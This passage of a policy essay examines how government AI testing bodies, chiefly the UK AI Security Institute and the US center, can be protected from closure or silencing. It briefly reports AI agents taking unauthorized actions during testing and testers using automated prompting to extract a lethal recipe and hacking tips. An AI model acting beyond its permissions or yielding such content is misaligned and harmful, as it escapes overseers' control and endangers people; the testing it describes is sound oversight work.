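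The new name also fit the institute's growing ties to security agencies. Kyle's letter listed the Defence Ministry's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre as partners. In September 2025, Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director. He wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the institute's mission had "sharpened and accelerated" that year. Such ties give powerful agencies a reason to defend the institute, as the TRAINS Taskforce does for the US center, but they also give the institute more to keep secret.

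### It publishes results for American models

The UK institute still publishes assessments of individual American frontier models, which the US center seems to have stopped doing after 2024. In April 2026, the institute reported on a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In August, the institute's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorized actions in the lab.

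The AI Security Institute also measures how far open models trail closed ones. It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had about the same hacking ability as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap holds, a dangerous ability in a closed model could appear within about half a year in a model that anyone can download. The institute has also released some of its testing software, so outsiders can repeat part of its work.

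Other findings go only to the companies. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, describes one test. When a model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The newspaper agreed not to name the model. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister and now the AI minister, said in a parliamentary answer that March (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that the institute had found many vulnerabilities in AI models.

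The companies publish some of these findings in their own reports. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK's AI Security Institute found and none that the US center found, according to Transformer. But each company decides what to include. The institute also says it cannot publish "the full scope" of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive.

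The prime minister controls another route to publication, because he can keep the institute's letters to him private if he dislikes their warnings. The institute wrote Burnham a four-page letter dated November 29, 2026, and his office released it the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute warned that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" and found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and called for an agreement among the G-20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

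The institute has been less responsive to Parliament. In July 2026, the Commons business committee asked to meet it as part of an inquiry into AI and work. The committee's chair complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that the institute did not confirm the request until September, and then offered a date when members would be away. The delay began around the time the institute changed departments, which may partly explain it.

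### Washington interrupted its access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without first giving it to the UK institute. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organizations did get access. At first, this appeared to be Anthropic's decision. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* described the company as having declined to submit the model (Ruberry, 2026).

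Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A US official said the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies." The White House wanted to secure American systems first, but its request did not rule out sharing the models later. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September. But a delay can still defeat the purpose of testing before release if the company does not wait for the British results.

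On October 12, the British government said the institute would keep its early access. Narayan had lobbied for this, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). He was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but added that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

Critics drew different lessons from the episode. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious," because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Compulsory testing might make a reluctant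 company cooperate, but a British law could not force the US government to let a model leave the country.

Britain is also becoming more dependent on the companies whose models its institute tests. The Treasury's October package included a new AI biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

### The international network dropped "safety" too

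Ten governments and institutions launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on November 21, 2024, about two weeks after Donald Trump won the US election. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's mission statement described its members as technical organizations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

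The members met in San Diego about a year later and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) dates the announcement to December 8, 2025. Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American members had already dropped "safety" from their own names. A neutral name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, though the announcement did not give that reason.

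The network still had all ten founding members when it was renamed, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). It has since published a list of key practices and open questions in AI measurement, which NIST also announced. Members then met in Seoul to continue the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The change was therefore mostly in name, since the same members are still developing shared methods.

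However, shared methods do not give a member access to models. Britain resolved the dispute over early access by negotiating with Washington. It has also made agreements with individual countries, including one with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June.

### Most other institutes have no legal powers

The table compares the US center and the UK institute with five bodies that belong to the network.

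| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Change of governing party since |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center | November 2023 | No law of its own | Yes, January 2025 |
| UK institute | November 2023 | No law of its own | Yes, July 2024 |
| Japan's institute | February 2024 | No law of its own | No |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | AI Act | Not comparable |
| Singapore's institute | May 2024 | No law of its own | No |
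| Canada's institute | November 2024 | No law of its own | No |
| South Korea's institute | November 2024 | AI law in force since January 2026 | Yes, June 2025 |

Japan and Canada have changed prime ministers since founding their institutes, but the same parties have stayed in power. South Korea is a better test because its voters replaced a conservative president with a liberal one. The country's AI law, passed before the election, provides for a safety institute, and the network's meeting in Seoul took place under the new president. The network's list of practices covers methods and does not show how many test results these institutes publish.

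The European Commission created the AI Office to help enforce the EU's AI Act. The act lets the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It set these powers to begin in August 2026. A developer that refuses a test therefore risks a fine, not just the bad publicity that would come from turning down the UK institute.

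These powers have limits. The act applies to models that companies offer in the European Union, so it may not cover one offered only to American organizations. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which is separate from the AI Office, needed months of talks before it could start testing Mythos 5 in September 2026, and it still did not have Mythos 5.1. The act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, so the AI Office might publish little of what it learns about a model.

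### Survival so far is weak evidence of strength

Under the rule in Lewis's American studies, the UK institute has faced an unfriendly government since July 2024, when Labour took office. But Labour wanted to strengthen the institute, and both Labour prime ministers since then have kept it, so its survival does not show how it would fare under ministers who opposed any government testing of AI models. The next British general election must take place by August 2029.

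The institutes are also too young for their survival to mean much. At the average termination rate for American agencies in Lewis's 2002 data, 3.9 percent a year, 89 percent of agencies would last three years. The seven bodies in the table have existed for a combined total of about 18 years. At that same rate, there would be a 48 percent chance that all seven would still exist.

The US center has had a harder test than the UK institute, because the Trump administration opposed much of its predecessor's AI policy. The center survived, but with a new purpose and less freedom to publish. A British government that disliked the institute's findings could impose similar limits without closing it. For example, ministers could tell the institute to stop publishing results for American models, and it has no law of its own that would prevent this.

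## What would make an AI evaluation body harder to close or silence?

A founding law best protects an evaluation body from being closed, and a legal duty to publish best protects it from being silenced. The leading bill in Congress would give the US center a founding law but let its director decide what to publish, so it would not have prevented the halt of June 2026. A Supreme Court ruling that same month weakened other protections, such as limits on firing agency heads.

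Closing an evaluation body takes away its money and staff and ends its work, while silencing it lets the testing continue but keeps the findings from the public. The ratings in the table are judgments based on past cases, not measurements.

| Protection | Against closure | Against silence |
|---|---|---|
| Founding law | Strong | Weak, unless it requires publication |
| Multi-year money | Moderate | Weak |
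| Fixed term for the director | Weak | Weak, unless courts allow limits on firing |
| Bipartisan board | Weak | Moderate |
| Duty to publish by a deadline | Weak | Strong |
| Home in an independent agency | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Several government customers | Moderate | Can make silence more likely |
| Expertise outside government | None for the body itself | Moderate |

### What Congress is considering

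The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the center by law within NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on June 25, 2026, a week after its introduction. AIP's tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after that vote. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. MeriTalk reported that four senators from both parties introduced a bill in February that would also establish the center by law. As of early December, no such law had been enacted.

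The House bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, twice the center's 2026 appropriation. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's sources blamed a House procedural rule that set a $20 million ceiling.

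Obernolte had already proposed $100 million in *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), a much broader draft he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan. The draft would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would have it license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice.

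The draft would also override many state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Transformer reported in July that opposition to overriding state laws had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress, so its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. One part, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on July 23 and would require independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee vote on the act, and for new language on containing AI models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER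 Act*, 2026).

### A founding law and multi-year money

Officials usually can't abolish a body created by law without Congress, and in Lewis's data such agencies were about half as likely as others to be abolished in a given year. A law can also list duties that officials may not drop. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the center to evaluate American models as well as those of foreign adversaries. The center would also have to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, whereas the White House has kept the threshold for its own review secret. The center's director would join White House discussions of AI policy, which might help because officials largely ignored the center in the dispute over Mythos and Fable.

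But a law does not guarantee money. The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force, but the office has had no funding since 1995. The mandate in the bill would also expire after five years. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the mandate would last nearly three years into the term of the president who takes office in January 2029. After that, opponents could end it just by blocking its renewal. Congress let the Global Engagement Center's mandate lapse in 2024.

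Funding that lasts several years protects a body from a single hostile budget. Congress can let an agency spend an appropriation over several years, or approve money for future years in advance. The center has already benefited from a similar arrangement, the two-year loan that probably dates from the Biden administration. The House bill authorizes funding for six years, but this only caps what Congress may appropriate each year and provides no money.

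Congress can also take back money it has approved. It traditionally funds the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead to shield it from political pressure, but in July 2025 it canceled about $1.1 billion already approved for the next two years. Even a body with secure funding can run tests that nobody outside the government sees.

### What the Supreme Court changed in June 2026

A fixed term can keep a director in office after the president changes, but it offers little protection unless the law also limits the reasons for firing. Such a limit might have helped Collin Burns, whom the White House removed after four days as the center's director.

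On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* made these limits on removal much harder to defend. President Trump had fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional because the commission exercises executive power and the president must control those who use it. The ruling overturned a 1935 decision that had supported independent agencies. Congress may still set a term of years, but the president can end it early.

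Three exceptions might matter to an evaluation body:

- In a separate case decided the same day, the Court upheld limits on firing the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. It relied on the bank's distinct history, which an AI testing body does not share.
- The Court did not explicitly decide about "inferior officers," who work under a more senior official. The center's director would probably be one, because the House bill has the Commerce Department appoint the director. In the first case on the question after the ruling, a district judge upheld protections for inferior officers, according to Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*. Higher courts could still disagree.
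- The Court noted that some offices have no executive power, and cited an earlier case about powers "of an investigative and informative nature." A body that only tests models and reports on them might qualify.

Congress may therefore have to choose between making the center powerful and making it independent. The House bill gives the center no power to regulate, which would support a claim that it only investigates and informs. Licensing auditors, as in the Great American AI Act, would weaken that claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's view that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. When courts strike down a limit on firing, they usually leave the rest of the law in force, so the president could gain full control of a strong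 body that Congress meant to be independent.

### Boards and independent homes

Members of a bipartisan board can protest publicly if their colleagues suppress a finding. But a president can now probably fire the other party's members from most boards that exercise executive power. A board also does little to prevent closure. Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment even though its board was split evenly between the parties.

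The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members, or a large majority, for a commission to act. But if an evaluation body's board had to approve every report under such a rule, a president could block publication by leaving seats empty. It would be safer to let staff publish unless a majority of the board votes to withhold a report and gives its reasons.

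Independent agencies traditionally sat outside the departments and had leaders whom presidents could not easily fire. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in the FTC case, warned that the ruling would upset agencies Congress had built around nonpartisan expertise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The head of a new independent agency might be no harder to fire than the center's current head, but the agency would still have its own budget and might avoid the conflict of interest at the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth.

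Congress could instead put the body in the legislative branch, where GAO already assesses technology. But presidents may challenge this arrangement too. In May 2025, the administration tried to fire Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office at the Library of Congress, a day after she released a report on AI that the president disagreed with (NTD's *Appeals Court Blocks Trump Admin’s Attempt to Remove Copyright Official*). An appeals court let her stay while she challenged the firing, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place on June 30, 2026 (Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026)). Lower courts must still decide how the FTC decision applies to her (IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026)). Even if she wins, Congress could close the body itself.

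Lawmakers have also discussed the Energy, State and Defense departments as homes for the center. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to put a separate, compulsory testing program in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department has useful computers and weapons expertise, but its secretary also answers to the president, and much of its weapons work is secret. The House bill would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study moving the center, and only within the Commerce Department.

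### Customers and outside experts

Agencies that rely on a body's work have a reason to defend it. The center's TRAINS Taskforce kept growing under an administration that disliked its predecessor's AI policy. But large agencies can build their own version, as Trump's June order told the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to do. Users who don't control the budget, like the local officials who relied on CISA, may be unable to prevent cuts.

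A security agency may be the customer most able to keep the center open and least interested in publication. It can read the full results privately, and it may want to keep a newly found weakness from rivals. Security agencies are not safe from politics either. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points to a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025, as well as CISA's losses. The center would be harder to silence if some of its customers, such as state governments choosing AI systems for schools and hospitals, needed public results.

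If officials silence the center, experts outside government can keep informing the public and give its former staff somewhere to continue their work. Leading AI companies already work regularly with outside testing groups, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, 2026). Mandatory audits would give such groups steady income.

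However, outside testers need the companies' cooperation to study unreleased models, and an auditor paid by a developer has a reason to avoid offending it. Outsiders can also face political pressure, as Stanford's researchers who studied election falsehoods did. Under the Great American AI Act, the center would license the auditors, so officials who controlled the center could pressure them too.

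### A duty to publish

A clause in the House bill headed "Optional publication" lets the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate," so an instruction like the one in June would be legal. The bill also bars the center from releasing information provided by a company unless the company consents, and exempts that information from the Freedom of Information Act. The center's own test scores are arguably not information from a company, but a company could claim that they reveal what it shared.

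Reporting deadlines can work if there is a penalty for missing them. DARPA delivered its 2003 report on Total Information Awareness after Congress threatened to cut off the program's funding. The same penalty would be a mistake for the center, because officials who wanted to weaken it could miss the deadline on purpose and Congress would then cut its funding. A better rule would let someone else publish the report if the deadline passes.

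Congress could write such a rule as follows:

1. The center must publish a report on every publicly available model it tests, American or foreign. The report is due 60 days after the test or the model's release, whichever is later.
2. Each report must name the model, list the dangers the center tested for, compare the overall results with those of similar models, and state whether the developer has fixed any serious weaknesses.
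3. The center may withhold instructions that would help someone cause harm, details of weaknesses that remain unfixed, trade secrets and classified information. These exceptions do not cover the basic facts listed in point 2.
4. An official who withholds anything must sign a public notice that names the exception and sets a date within 90 days for reviewing the decision.
5. GAO and the center's two oversight committees in Congress receive the full report. GAO checks the omissions, and if the center misses the deadline, GAO publishes the basic facts.
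6. No official may order a general halt to publication.

### How the rule would have worked in June 2026

Point 6 would have made the general halt illegal. Officials worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons could still have withheld dangerous details, but they would have had to sign a notice for each report.

Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, is a useful example. The center apparently tested Anthropic's model days before export controls took it offline on June 12. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned the government about a loophole in the model's limits on finding software flaws. If the center tested Fable, its report would have been due around August 10 and would have shown how well the model could attack software compared with its rivals, and whether Anthropic had closed any serious loophole the center found. If a loophole was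 still open, the center could have left out how it worked.

The report would have come too late to influence the controls, which the Commerce Department lifted on June 30. But it would have let the public judge whether the center's evidence supported them. Even before the halt, the center was keeping most of its results on American models private, and the rule would have changed that too.

Officials could still get around the rule. They could stop testing American models, so the House bill's duty to evaluate them matters. They could also classify the overall result and argue that the president's authority over national security secrets overrides the rule. The government has already cited national security, among other reasons, for withholding its records on the White House's review framework. Testing would remain voluntary, so a company that disliked publicity could refuse to take part. The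 rule also leaves out models that developers offer only to selected partners, and those may be the most dangerous.

### The democratic objection

Voters may legitimately elect people who want to end an evaluation body. They may think it wastes money, duplicates private testing or slows useful technology. Many critics of the government's disinformation offices believed the government should not do such work at all, and strong legal protection would have forced them to keep paying for it after they won an election. An AI evaluation body could also make mistakes, such as designing tests that favor established companies, and protecting the body would make those mistakes harder to correct.

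Chief Justice John Roberts made a version of this argument in the FTC case. He wrote that when officials use power badly, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." He added that making an agency independent of the president often makes it more dependent on Congress rather than free of politics.

This is a strong argument against making a body nearly impossible to close, but a much weaker defense of silencing one, because voters cannot blame anyone for a decision they do not know about. The White House would neither confirm nor explain the June halt. By contrast, Britain's government said openly in 2010 that it wanted to end identity cards, estimated the savings, and won a vote in Parliament, so people who disagreed knew whom to hold responsible.

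A duty to publish therefore fits majority rule better than a director whom nobody can fire. Congress can repeal the duty by passing another law, and until then voters have more evidence about whether the body is worth keeping. Congress could also require the commerce secretary to announce any closure 60 days ahead, give reasons, release finished reports and name whoever will take over the work.

Officials may give misleading reasons for closing an agency. The study of British executive agencies found that missing performance targets did not make closure more likely, so a minister who cites poor performance may have another motive. If the agency's results are public, opponents can check the minister's claim before the agency closes.
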